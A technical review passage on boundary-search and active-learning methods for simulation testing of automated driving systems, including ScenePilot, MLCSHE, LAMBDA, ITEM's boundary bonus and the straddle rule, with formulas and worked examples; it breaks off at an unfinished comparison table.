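*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for steering. It starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the safe-distance rules of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and removes their margins by assuming that every vehicle reacts instantly and brakes as hard as it can. If the clearance in the direction of the coming collision is too short to avoid it by braking, the method calculates how far the vehicles could move apart in the other direction before impact, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ for a relative acceleration $a$ and a remaining time $t$. With 5 m/s² and one second left, that is 2.5 m, more than the width of a car. The resulting feasibility score is negative when no combination of braking and steering could prevent the collision.

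The assumption about the other vehicle matters as much as the car's braking limit. A car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s needs a gap of about 7 m if the vehicle in front keeps its speed. If that vehicle brakes to a standstill at the same maximum rate as the car, the gap needs to be about 35 m.

ScenePilot then trains the surrounding vehicles by trial and error to endanger the car while keeping the average feasibility score above a chosen level. A small neural network, trained during the search, estimates the danger. Ruan and colleagues vary the level to move from easily avoidable collisions to barely avoidable ones. On the SafeBench benchmark, their method raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points while keeping the scenarios physically valid. Driving systems trained further on these scenarios crashed less often. The method collects failures between the inner and outer edges without mapping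 either edge.

Excluding unavoidable crashes can hide the unsafe driving that led to them. A crash can be unavoidable from the moment the other vehicle moves because the car was already passing a line of slower traffic too fast. A test that fixes the car's starting speed, as the cut-in test does at 30 m/s, can't show whether a more careful driver would have slowed down earlier. The speed at impact also matters, because halving it removes three quarters of the kinetic energy. It makes sense to keep unavoidable crashes out of the failure count but still record how the car behaved in them.

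### When repeated runs disagree

Unstable results like those Osikowicz and colleagues found in CARLA also occur outside driving. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an industrial lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm that can each produce different outcomes from identical test inputs.

How a tester should handle variation between runs depends on its cause. Some of it comes from the simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites earlier work that found a third of CARLA scenarios potentially unstable, partly because of bugs and the rendering engine. Engineers should repair such faults, because no real car has them. But *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated one simulation 30 times and found variation even without artificial sensor noise.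 It traces this to parallel programs with varying computing times and to the solver in the car's motion controller. A real car can have both sources of variation, so forcing identical runs would hide behaviour that matters on the road.

Discarding unstable cases is also a mistake in a boundary search, because many of them would be the closest to the boundary. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its test cases unstable, depending on how it defined a failure, and left them out of its dataset. That is sensible for training a classifier on clean examples.

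Liu and colleagues ran every case three times, and their results support this. When the car itself turned left across oncoming traffic, only five of 91 cases produced collisions, and none of the five did so in all three runs. When the other vehicle turned left, 55 of 99 cases produced collisions, and all 55 did so in every run. Outcomes seem to differ between runs most often where a system barely copes, although in the left-turn test the change from safe to hazardous was sharp.

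A boundary defined by a failure probability need not use 50%. In general it is the set of points $x$ where

$$P\big(f(x) > f_b\big) = p_{th},$$

and $p_{th}$ is a second threshold that the tester has to choose. Suppose the chance of a hazardous result falls evenly from 90% at a gap of 45 m to 10% at 50 m. With $p_{th}$ at 50% the edge lies at 47.5 m, and with $p_{th}$ at 10% it lies at 50 m. For a safety test, 50% is hard to defend, since it accepts scenarios in which the car fails four times in ten.

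Testers often set a threshold on collision probability without noticing, through the rule they use to combine repeated runs. Liu and colleagues, for example, count a case as failed if any of its three runs ends in a collision. A case with a collision rate of $p$ per run then fails with probability $1-(1-p)^3$, which reaches one half when $p$ is about 21%. With ten runs, it would reach one half when $p$ is about 7%.

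### How many repeats it takes

If a scenario fails either 40% or 60% of the time and the tester labels it by the majority result of repeated runs, the label is wrong 35% of the time with three runs. With 11 runs it is still wrong 25% of the time, and reducing the error to 5% takes about 65 runs. Sharifi and colleagues report an average of five minutes per run in CARLA, so 65 runs would take more than five hours for one point in the parameter space.

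The tester can save runs by not fixing their number in advance. If they stop as soon as one result has occurred eight more times than the other, they need 37 runs on average and are wrong about 4% of the time. Low failure rates instead require many consecutive successes. To rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs 29 runs without a failure, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299 such runs.

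### Searching for a probabilistic boundary

Sharifi and colleagues avoid repeating each point by borrowing evidence from its neighbours. Their method, MLCSHE, which they first posted in January 2023, calls a region unsafe when more than a share $p_{th}$ of the inputs in it are unsafe. To judge one input, it counts the unsafe runs among all those within a fixed distance and calculates a 95% confidence interval for their true share, from a lower limit $L$ to an upper limit $U$. The score is

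$$\frac{\max\big(|U - p_{th}|,\ |L - p_{th}|\big)}{\max\big(p_{th},\ 1 - p_{th}\big)},$$

and the search looks for low values. With $p_{th}$ at 10%, one unsafe run among ten neighbours gives an interval from 2% to 40% and a score of 0.34. Ten among a hundred gives an interval from 5.5% to 17.4% and a score of 0.08. The observed share is 10% in both cases, but the search treats an input as close to the boundary only when it has enough runs nearby to support that.

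The experiment varied the driving scenario and also what Pylot's obstacle detector reported, so that the results would apply to any detector and not just the one in use. This gave 29 parameters: seven for the scenario and 11 for each of two detected obstacles. MLCSHE evolves scenarios and detector reports as two separate populations and combines them for each run. Sharifi and colleagues compared it with random search and an ordinary genetic algorithm, with $p_{th}$ at 10%, about 1,300 simulations per search and ten repeats of each method. They counted the solutions whose score was below a limit and which differed from one another by more than a fifth of the greatest possible distance:

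| Score limit | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

At a confidence-interval limit of 0.10, MLCSHE found about three times as many distinct solutions as the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm did better at 0.03, probably because it kept sampling the same few places. No method could have reached 0.01, because an interval that narrow needs more than 4,000 runs in a single neighbourhood, three times the budget of the whole search.

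The neighbourhood also blurs the boundary. Suppose every run is perfectly repeatable and the result switches from hazardous to safe at exactly 47.3 m. With one parameter and a neighbourhood that reaches 5 m in each direction, the share of unsafe inputs drops to 10% only at 51.3 m, so the method would put the edge 4 m inside the safe region. The method cannot distinguish variation between repeats of the same input from variation between neighbouring inputs. The confidence interval is also less reliable than it looks, because it is calculated as if the runs were independent draws from the neighbourhood, whereas the search generates new runs from earlier ones that scored well. Sharifi and colleagues had no full grid of results to compare with, which would have been impossible in 29 dimensions. Their counts therefore measure how many different places the search found near its estimated boundary,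 not how accurate that estimate was.

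## Giving extra value to regions that straddle the threshold

A tester can decide where to run next by scoring regions of the parameter space instead of single points. If a region contains both a hazardous run and an acceptable one, any path between them must cross the boundary, so new runs there will help locate it. The Integrated Accelerated Testing and Evaluation Method (ITEM), which Wu and colleagues (2025) tested on the cut-in, gives such regions a bonus.

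### The search, step by step

ITEM starts with random runs across the whole parameter space. It then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate models to all the runs so far.
2. Use the results to split the parameter space into smaller and smaller parts, or *subspaces*.
3. Give each subspace a score.
4. Simulate new concrete scenarios in the subspaces with the best scores.

The loop ends when a surrogate model predicts held-back runs well enough.

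The idea of splitting the space comes from *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique best known from programs that play Go. A Go program treats the possible moves as branches of a tree and spends more trials on the branches that have gone well. A continuous parameter space has no separate moves, so the search must first divide the space into parts that serve as branches. *Learning Search Space Partition for Black-box Optimization using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) introduced LA-MCTS, an algorithm that learns this division from the results and updates it as new ones come in. LAMBDA, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, adapts LA-MCTS to driving tests, and ITEM builds on LAMBDA.

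To split a subspace, LAMBDA sorts its runs into two clusters, one with higher results and one with lower. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then places a flat surface between the clusters. Each side becomes a *child* of the original subspace, the *parent*, and LAMBDA splits the children in the same way. LAMBDA doesn't split a subspace if it holds too few runs (fewer than 10 in the two-parameter tests) or if the tree has reached its maximum depth (eight levels in those tests).

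Suppose the first 100 runs of the cut-in show high DNDA mainly at gaps under 60 m. The first split might then be a plane near 60 m. In the worst of the runs with shorter gaps, the other vehicle is probably slow, so the next split might separate low speeds from high ones. After several splits, a few small subspaces surround the hazards and larger ones cover the rest of the box.

These splits separate higher results from lower ones within each subspace without using the 0.8 threshold, so a subspace can easily contain runs from both sides of it.

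### Correcting for uneven sampling

LA-MCTS scores a child $B$ of a parent $A$ with

$$\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{x \in B} f(x) + 2c_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_A}{n_B}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of runs in the two subspaces and the tester chooses $c_p$. The average result rewards danger, and the square root rewards subspaces with few runs. This is the same balance between exploitation and exploration as in the upper confidence bound for single points.

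The number of runs is a poor measure of how well the search has covered a subspace, because it doesn't account for the subspace's size. Suppose $B$ takes up a tenth of the parent's volume, its sibling $C$ the other nine tenths, and each contains six runs. Both get the same exploration term, although runs are nine times as dense in $B$. As the search gathers more runs around the first hazard it finds, it cuts that area into ever smaller pieces, and each piece looks underexplored because it contains few runs. Wu and colleagues call this sampling bias. It can keep LA-MCTS stuck in one hazardous domain even after it has found others.

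LAMBDA replaces the number of runs with their density. Its exploration term is $c_p \log(\bar\rho_A/\bar\rho_B)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average density of runs in a subspace. In the example, with density measured as runs per unit of volume and a natural logarithm, the term is $-1.61\,c_p$ for the small subspace and $+0.59\,c_p$ for the large one, so it favors sampling the large one.

LAMBDA also uses density to correct the average result. It weights each run by the inverse of the density around it, so runs in sparse areas count for more. Suppose a subspace has nine runs clustered around a hazard, each with a DNDA of 0.95, and one isolated run with a DNDA of 0.30. The plain average is 0.89. If the density is nine times as high in the cluster, the nine runs together count as much as the isolated one. The weighted average is then about 0.63, which is a fairer estimate of the danger in the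 whole subspace.

LAMBDA can also choose several subspaces at once, which is useful when a tester has several machines. To do this, it ignores the intermediate levels of the tree, compares all the final subspaces directly and samples the best few.

#### What the correction achieved

Wu and colleagues judged LAMBDA by how well its runs could predict the rest of the parameter space. They fitted a simple interpolating model to the runs and let it label every point of a grid as hazardous or not. The *recall* is the share of truly hazardous points that the model labels hazardous. The *precision* is the share of the points it labels hazardous that really are. The F2 score combines the two:

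$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The F2 score penalises missed hazards more than false alarms. A model with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.80 scores 0.92, while one with the two values swapped scores 0.83.

On a two-parameter test function with four hazardous domains, one near each corner, LA-MCTS stayed at an F2 of about 0.25 because it concentrated on a single corner. LAMBDA passed 0.95 after 1,500 runs, while random search needed around 50,000. On a five-parameter function with five domains, LAMBDA averaged 0.98 after 50,000 runs and LA-MCTS 0.4. One LAMBDA search undersampled the third domain for its first 35,000 runs, until the low density there raised the score enough for the search to return.

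TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimization that searches several small zones independently, came closest to LAMBDA's performance on the five-parameter function. Its best search covered all five domains sooner than LAMBDA did, but in its worst, several zones converged on the same domains and the F2 reached only 0.45. A tester who doesn't know how many domains exist can't tell a good search from a bad one, so a more consistent method is worth using even if it is somewhat slower.

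The result from traffic simulation is less impressive. Wu and colleagues simulated their example of a car that must brake or swerve when the vehicle in front stops, and varied the gap to that vehicle and the speed of the car behind in the next lane. LAMBDA reached an F2 of 0.96 after 5,000 runs, but the full grid had only 10,000 points. Even random search passed 0.9 within that many runs, because hazards filled a large part of the parameter space.

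### The full score in ITEM

Wu and colleagues keep LAMBDA's correction for density and add two things, the error of a surrogate model and the boundary bonus. The score of a child $B$ of a parent $A$ is

$$\bar V \cdot E_\epsilon + c_p \cdot E_\rho.$$

$\bar V$ is the child's hazard level plus its bonus, after scaling. The hazard level is the density-weighted average of the metric, as in LAMBDA. $E_\rho$ is $\ln(\bar\rho_A/\bar\rho_B)$, which is high where runs are sparse.

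$E_\epsilon$ measures the surrogate error by comparing the average prediction error in the child with that in the parent. The surrogate is a neural network that ITEM trains on bird's-eye pictures of the vehicles' paths. If the network predicts badly in a subspace, more runs there should help it learn. The group introduced this term in a separate 2024 paper on testing with two surrogate models. Because the term multiplies the hazard level, a subspace with poor predictions but little danger gains less from it than a dangerous one. A network that learns to tell hazardous runs from acceptable ones will probably make many of its errors near the threshold, so this term may direct the search towards the boundary even without a bonus.

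The hazard term could easily outweigh exploration and keep the search near one hazard. ITEM therefore scales it in two steps. It first divides each subspace's value by the highest value of any subspace (for a metric whose minimum is zero), which gives a number $x$ between 0 and 1. It then calculates

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{1 - \log_{10} x},$$

with $G(0) = 0$. This raises low values much more than high ones. A subspace with half the top value gets 0.77, and one with a tenth of it still gets 0.50. The surrogate error goes through the same two steps.

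### The boundary bonus

A *boundary subspace* is one in which the search has observed at least one result above the threshold and at least one below it. The size of the bonus depends on only two of its runs, the hazardous run nearest the threshold, with result $f^+$, and the acceptable run nearest the threshold, with result $f^-$. "Nearest" refers to the value of the metric and not to the position of the run in the parameter space. With $f_{up}$ and $f_{low}$ as the highest and lowest values the metric can take, the bonus is

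$$V_b = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sqrt{\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{f^+ - f_b}{f_{up} - f_b}\right)} + \sqrt{\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{f_b - f^-}{f_b - f_{low}}\right)}\right].$$

Each fraction is the distance from the threshold divided by the greatest possible distance on that side. It is 0 for a result at the threshold and 1 for a result at the end of the scale. Multiplying by $\pi/2$ and taking the sine keeps the value between 0 and 1, and so does the square root.

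For example, DNDA runs from 0 to 1 and has a threshold of 0.8. If a subspace's nearest results are 0.9 and 0.6, the hazardous result is 0.1 above the threshold, which is half of the possible 0.2. Half of a quarter turn is 45°, whose sine is 0.707, and the square root of that is 0.84. The acceptable result is 0.2 below the threshold, a quarter of the possible 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.62. The bonus is the average of 0.84 and 0.62, which is 0.73.

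As new runs return results closer to the threshold, the bonus shrinks:

| Nearest hazardous result | Nearest acceptable result | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.07 |

A low bonus means that the search has bracketed the threshold closely, so other subspaces can take over.

Because of the square root, the bonus shrinks slowly as results approach the threshold. Close to the threshold, both distances have to fall to a quarter of their values to halve the bonus, so a subspace keeps some priority until its results are very near 0.8. DNDA has only 0.2 of its range above the threshold and 0.8 below it, so a hazardous result 0.02 above the threshold adds as much to the bonus as an acceptable result 0.08 below it. A different threshold would change this ratio, so the tester's choice of $f_b$ also determines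 how much precision the search requires on each side.

#### How the bonus changes the ranking

Suppose a search has three subspaces. One lies inside a hazardous domain, one straddles the threshold and one has only produced acceptable runs. The table shows the scaled hazard term $\bar V$ for each, first without a bonus and then with the two bonuses from the examples above:

| Subspace | Weighted average DNDA | No bonus | Bonus of 0.73 | Bonus of 0.30 |
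|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Straddling the threshold | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| All acceptable | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Without a bonus, the inside of the domain ranks first. A bonus of 0.73 puts the straddling subspace ahead. If the weighted average stays the same, the inside of the domain leads again by a small margin once the straddling subspace's nearest results are 0.82 and 0.78.

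Exploration can still outweigh the bonus. LAMBDA used a $c_p$ of 0.25 in its traffic test. With that setting and equal surrogate errors, the acceptable subspace ranks above the straddling one, despite its lower value (0.55 against 1.00), once runs are about six times as dense in the straddling subspace.

The bonus affects only the choice of subspace. Within that subspace, LAMBDA does not target the point where the metric probably crosses 0.8. It picks a random or evenly spread point when there are few parameters and uses Bayesian optimization when there are many. How closely the runs follow the edge therefore depends on the size of the subspaces. Eight levels of splitting produce at most 256 subspaces. If these were equal boxes in the cut-in's parameter space, each would span about a sixth of every range, which is 13 m for the gap. Real subspaces are unequal and become smaller where the search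 has made many runs. By comparison, repeated halving along a single line would get within 13 m of the crossing in three runs.

#### Switching the bonus off at random

Early in a search, the first boundary subspaces are simply those around the first hazards that the random runs happened to hit. A bonus at that stage could keep the search near those hazards before it has looked elsewhere. ITEM therefore ignores the bonus at random, with a probability that falls as the number of runs $N$ grows:

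$$P_{drop} = \begin{cases} 1 - N/k & \text{if } N < k \\ 0 & \text{if } N \geq k. \end{cases}$$

Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea from *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If the tester sets $k$ to 1,000, ITEM has a 90% chance of skipping a given bonus after 100 runs and a 50% chance after 500. After 1,000 runs, it always applies the bonus.

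On average, a bonus is therefore worth $N/k$ of its full value until the run total $N$ reaches $k$. Wu and colleagues say that the right $k$ depends on the number of parameters and the budget. It also depends on how long the search needs to find every domain, which the tester does not know. If $k$ is too small, the search starts refining the first edges before it has found all the domains. If $k$ is larger than the budget, the bonus never reaches its full value.

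### Results with and without the bonus

To measure the effect of the bonus, Wu and colleagues compared ITEM with a version that used their earlier score. They ran both on the cut-in (2,750 runs) and on two mathematical functions. The two-parameter function has two circular hazardous domains, each with a radius of 2, in a square with sides of 40, so hazards fill about 1.6% of the square. Each search of this function used 900 runs. The four-parameter function has four round domains, and each search used 30,000 runs. Mathematical functions produce no pictures of traffic, so the surrogate error played no part in those two tests.

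They used three measures, each with a maximum of 1. Grid F2 is the score described above, applied to the predictions of ITEM's surrogate across the grid. Volume accuracy measures how well the box-shaped domains that ITEM draws around the hazards overlap with the true ones, and position accuracy measures how close their centres are.

| Test | Version | Grid F2 | Volume accuracy | Position accuracy |
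|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter function | with bonus | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| | without | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.973 |
| Cut-in (three parameters) | with bonus | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| | without | 0.953 | 0.876 | 0.778 |
| Four-parameter function | with bonus | 0.962 | 0.845 | 0.980 |
| | without | 0.952 | 0.840 | 0.973 |

The bonus clearly helped in the cut-in. The position error, as a share of the distance from the true domain's centre to its corner, fell from 22% to 9%, and volume accuracy rose by 0.035. On the two functions, the gains in both measures were 0.02 or less.

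Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the domains. The functions have round domains, so even a search that concentrates on the centre produces scattered runs on every side, and a box around them has roughly the right centre. The hazards in the cut-in have a rectangular distribution that extends further in some directions than in others, so a search that concentrates on the worst results may miss one end of the domain, which shifts the centre of the box. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one traffic scenario with one driving system. Unlike the functions, the cut-in also had a surrogate error in its score.

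The bonus probably also helps because of how ITEM draws its boxes. ITEM places each side at the outermost hazardous run found in that direction, so a few runs near the edge can change the whole box, and the bonus tends to supply those runs. A method that drew domains differently might benefit less.

Grid F2 hardly changed with the bonus. It was slightly lower in two tests and slightly higher in the third. This is a little surprising, because points near the edge are the hardest to classify, and more runs there should have helped the surrogate classify them. The bonus seems to have improved the boxes but not the predictions used to calculate F2.

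Wu and colleagues conclude that the bonus does not make the search less efficient. F2 supports this only in a limited sense, because it measures how well a model predicts the grid, not how many hazards the search found. A search could find far fewer hazardous runs and still produce a model that classifies the grid equally well, so the comparison doesn't show how many hazards a tester would give up for a better boundary.

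The paper reports one value for each measure, with no variance and no mention of repeated searches. Results could vary between searches because both versions begin with random runs and ITEM also switches its bonus off at random. The group had repeated most of its LAMBDA experiments ten times. Without repeats, differences of 0.005 or 0.01 are too small to interpret. The improvement in position from 0.778 to 0.911 is more likely to be real because it is much larger, but a single unlucky search without the bonus could also have produced it.

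The adaptive search as a whole made a much bigger difference than the bonus. With random sampling, F2 was 0.829 on the two-parameter function, 0.855 on the cut-in and 0.029 on the four-parameter function, where random runs found almost no hazards. ITEM without the bonus scored at least 0.95 on all three.

### Cases the bonus handles badly

The formula for the bonus implies several weaknesses. They are inferences from the formula and not results that Wu and colleagues report.

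The bonus assumes that results approach the threshold as runs approach the boundary, which isn't true if the metric jumps there. For example, if DNDA drops from 1 to 0.6 at a gap of 47.3 m, runs at 30 m and 70 m give a bonus of 0.81. Runs at 47.2 m and 47.4 m give the same bonus, although they locate the boundary to within 20 cm. The search therefore keeps sampling a subspace where more runs add almost no information, until the density of runs there is high enough to shift sampling elsewhere. A subspace with a gradually changing metric loses its bonus after a few results close to the threshold, even if its boundary is known less precisely.

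A system that returns only pass or fail is the extreme case. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, with a threshold of 0.5, every boundary subspace has a bonus of exactly 1 once it contains both results, however many runs are added. The bonus then shows where the boundary is but does not measure how much work remains. A tester could avoid both problems by measuring the distance between the nearest hazardous and acceptable runs in the parameter space instead of the distance between their results.

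Even with a gradual metric, two runs with close results can lower a subspace's bonus while much of the boundary inside it is still unmapped. In the cut-in, the boundary is a surface, and a subspace may contain a large patch of it. Results of 0.82 and 0.78 at one corner of the patch reduce the bonus to 0.30 for the whole subspace, no matter how little is known about the other corner. Further splitting helps because each new subspace then needs its own pair of close results before its bonus falls, but the search has to make more runs in the subspace before it can split it again.

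A subspace with only acceptable runs gets no bonus, even if it contains an undiscovered hazard. If a hazardous pocket fills 5% of a subspace, ten random runs there miss it about 60% of the time, and the search then treats the subspace as if it had no boundary. The bonus is zero whether the worst result is 0.10 or a near miss of 0.79. A near miss does raise the weighted average a little, but otherwise only the density term and the surrogate error can bring the search back to the subspace. The bonus therefore helps refine edges the search has already found, while finding new domains depends on the rest of the score.

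The splits can also hide a boundary, because they try to separate hazardous runs from acceptable ones, and a clean separation can remove the bonus where it would be most useful. For example, if the runs so far are hazardous at gaps up to 45 m and acceptable from 60 m upwards, a split at 52 m leaves only hazardous runs in the first child and only acceptable runs in the second. Neither child gets a bonus, although the boundary at 47.3 m lies inside the first. The parent contains both kinds of run and does get the bonus, which may lead the search to this part of the tree but doesn't help it choose between the children. Only a new acceptable run between 47.3 and 52 m would make the first child a boundary subspace.

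### Other ways to find the boundary

The idea of directing the search at the boundary is older than ITEM. *Accelerate test method of automated driving system based on hazardous boundary search*, by Zhu, Fan and colleagues at Jilin University (2023), presented a faster way to test driving systems by searching for the hazardous boundary. ITEM's tests do not include this method, so they can't show which of the two finds the boundary with fewer runs.

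Wu and colleagues compared ITEM with a 2022 method from Zhu's group that fits Gaussian distributions to clusters of hazardous runs. ITEM had the higher volume accuracy in all three tests, for example 0.911 against 0.626 in the cut-in. Because both methods worked from the runs that ITEM had chosen, the result supports ITEM's way of drawing domains but does not test the two groups' ways of searching for them.

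The method in *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* has a different aim, which is to choose a limited set of concrete scenarios that represents the whole parameter space. It combines a search at several levels of detail with a genetic algorithm. In tests with a braking vehicle ahead and with a cut-in, it produced these results:

| Method | Coverage of the parameter space | Error in the fitted boundary |
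|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage method | 100% | 8% |
| Combinatorial testing | 86.5% | 14% |
| Random (Monte Carlo) sampling | 84.3% | 19% |
| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 7% |

Importance sampling had the smallest boundary error, but it also covered the least of the space. A large boundary bonus could have the same effect, because the search would map the edges of the domains it has found accurately but leave too few runs elsewhere to find the others. The full-coverage method covered the whole space, and its boundary error was within one percentage point of importance sampling's. However, these percentages are based on that method's own measure of coverage and its own scenarios, so a tester cannot compare its 8% error with ITEM's volume accuracy of 0.911.

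## Scoring single points with a surrogate model

ITEM scores whole subspaces, but a tester who uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate model can score single points. Here $m$ is the predicted mean at a point, $s$ is the standard deviation of that prediction and $t$ is the threshold. These are the $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $f_b$ of the earlier formulas.

Suppose the metric is the lowest time to collision during a run, and a run counts as hazardous below 1.0 s. The tester has three candidates for the next simulation:

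| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a hazardous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 s | 0.3 s | 37% |
| B | 2.0 s | 0.8 s | 11% |
| C | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | almost 100% |

A lies close to the predicted boundary, with other runs nearby. B lies in a region with few runs, where the model predicts a safe result with little confidence. C lies inside a hazardous domain that the search has already found.

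### The straddle rule

Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005), score each candidate with

$$1.96\,s - |m - t|$$

and run the one with the highest score. The rule rewards uncertainty and penalises distance from the threshold. Under the model, the result has a 95% chance of falling between $m - 1.96s$ and $m + 1.96s$. If the threshold lies inside that interval, the score is its distance from the nearer end. B's interval runs from 0.43 to 3.57 s, so B scores 0.57. A's runs from 0.51 to 1.69 s, for a score of 0.49. C's ends at 0.40 s, well short of the threshold, and C scores −0.60. The next run goes to B.

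Bryan and colleagues compared the rule with simpler ones on mathematical functions. They counted the runs that each rule needed before the model put 99% of test points on the correct side of the threshold (95% for the function with four parameters):

| Rule | Two parameters, smooth | Two parameters, with jumps | Four parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Highest chance of misclassification | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
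| Largest standard deviation | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Chance of misclassification × standard deviation | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Choosing the point that the model is most likely to misclassify did worst. Once that search found a point near the boundary, it kept sampling close by and never explored the rest of the space. Choosing the most uncertain point did better but placed many runs far from the threshold. The two rules that combine these criteria performed about equally well, so the exact formula may matter less than using both criteria.

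Straddle may also place too many runs at the limits of the parameter ranges. The standard deviation tends to be largest there because runs can lie on only one side of a limit. In the cut-in, Straddle could therefore choose too many gaps of almost 110 m, where nothing interesting is likely to happen.

### Confidence intervals with a guarantee

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) uses intervals both to choose runs and to decide which points need no more runs. In each round, its algorithm calculates the interval $m \pm ks$ for every point in a finite set of candidates, where $k$ sets the width, and keeps only the part that overlaps with all of that candidate's earlier intervals. When the remaining interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, give or take a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the algorithm labels the candidate hazardous or acceptable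 and drops it from the search. With $k = 1.96$, it would label C immediately.

The algorithm runs the most ambiguous remaining candidate, which is the one with the threshold deepest inside its interval. If $k$ is 1.96 and the algorithm ignores the earlier intervals, this is the straddle rule.

Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with a probability the tester chooses in advance, any mislabelled candidate has a true value within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. If the threshold is 1 s and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 s, a scenario labelled acceptable has a time to collision of at least 0.9 s. The proof assumes that the metric is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the tester already knows, with normally distributed measurement noise. Testers don't know the right kernel for driving software, so they estimate it from the same runs they use to draw the map.

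The proof also needs wide intervals that keep growing. In round $n$, with $|D|$ candidates and an accepted failure probability of $\delta$, the factor is

$$k = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 n^2}{6\delta}}.$$

For the 27,000 grid points of the cut-in and a $\delta$ of 5%, $k$ starts at 5.2 and reaches 7.4 by the thousandth run. C lies eight standard deviations from the threshold, so even C would only just qualify for a label. Gotovos and colleagues used a constant $k$ of 3 in their experiments because the theoretical value is very conservative. The guarantee therefore does not cover their searches, which mapped slow internet connections and algae in Lake Zurich and performed about as well as straddle.

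A fixed set of candidates becomes impractical as parameters are added, because it grows as fast as a full grid. Bryan and colleagues instead drew new random candidates each time they chose a point. On the smooth two-parameter function, cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 31 raised the number of runs only from 106 to 123. In *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, Shekhar and Javidi (2019) divide the space into cells and split them more finely near the threshold. The computation needed to choose points grows only linearly with the number of parameters, but their guarantee also assumes a known kernel.

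### The ratio from reliability engineering

Structural engineers face a similar problem when they estimate how often a structure will fail under random loads. Their standard score is

$$\frac{|m-t|}{s},$$

and the lowest value wins. The ratio counts how many standard deviations separate the prediction from the threshold. It is 0.33 for A, 1.25 for B and 8 for C, so this rule picks A. Engineers often stop when no candidate has a ratio below 2, which *REAK* (2020) translates into a chance of less than 2.3% that the model has a point on the wrong side.

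The ratio ranks candidates in the same order as the chance of misclassification, the rule that got stuck in the tests by Bryan and colleagues. On the predicted boundary, $m$ equals $t$, so the ratio is zero whether $s$ is 0.05 or 0.8. Straddle would score those two points 0.10 and 1.57. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, calls the ratio degenerate in a continuous space because every point on the predicted boundary gets the same best score, including points far outside normal operation.

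Reliability engineers usually avoid the problem by choosing points from a fixed pool drawn at random from the expected operating conditions. For a cut-in, the pool would hold many ordinary lane changes and few extreme ones. A fixed pool probably also keeps the search from getting stuck, because the search has to move on once it has used the points in one place. The pool is suitable for estimating how often failures occur, but less so for mapping the whole boundary, because it contains few points in the rare parts of the space.

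### Expected improvement for contours

In ordinary optimization, expected improvement is the average amount by which a new run should beat the best result so far. Two groups adapted the idea to boundaries in 2008. As Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016) explain in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, the version by Ranjan and colleagues counts a run as useful if its result $Y$ lands near the threshold. The gain is greatest when $Y$ equals $t$ and drops to zero when $Y$ is more than $\kappa s$ away, with $\kappa$ usually about 2. Bichon and colleagues measure the gain by the distance itself, and Ranjan and colleagues by its square:

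$$\text{Bichon: } \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \kappa s - |Y-t|)\big] \qquad \text{Ranjan: } \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \kappa^2 s^2 - (Y-t)^2)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the results that the model considers possible.

*Sequential design of computer experiments* (2010) shows that both formulas multiply a quantity that depends only on the ratio, by the standard deviation $s$ in Bichon's rule and by $s^2$ in Ranjan's. If two candidates have the same ratio, the one with twice the standard deviation scores twice as high under Bichon's rule and four times as high under Ranjan's. The paper also corrects a mistake in the formula that Ranjan and colleagues published.

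Bingham and colleagues applied Ranjan's rule to a simulator of flows from the Colima volcano in Mexico. They wanted to find the combinations of flow volume and ground friction at which the flow reaches a height of 1 m at a critical location. After 32 initial runs, they used the rule to choose a point near the predicted contour where the standard deviation was fairly large.

### Why sensible rules disagree

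The table scores the three candidates with each rule, using a $\kappa$ of 2 for Bichon and 1.96 for Ranjan. It adds a rule for finding the worst case, which picks the lowest plausible time to collision:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
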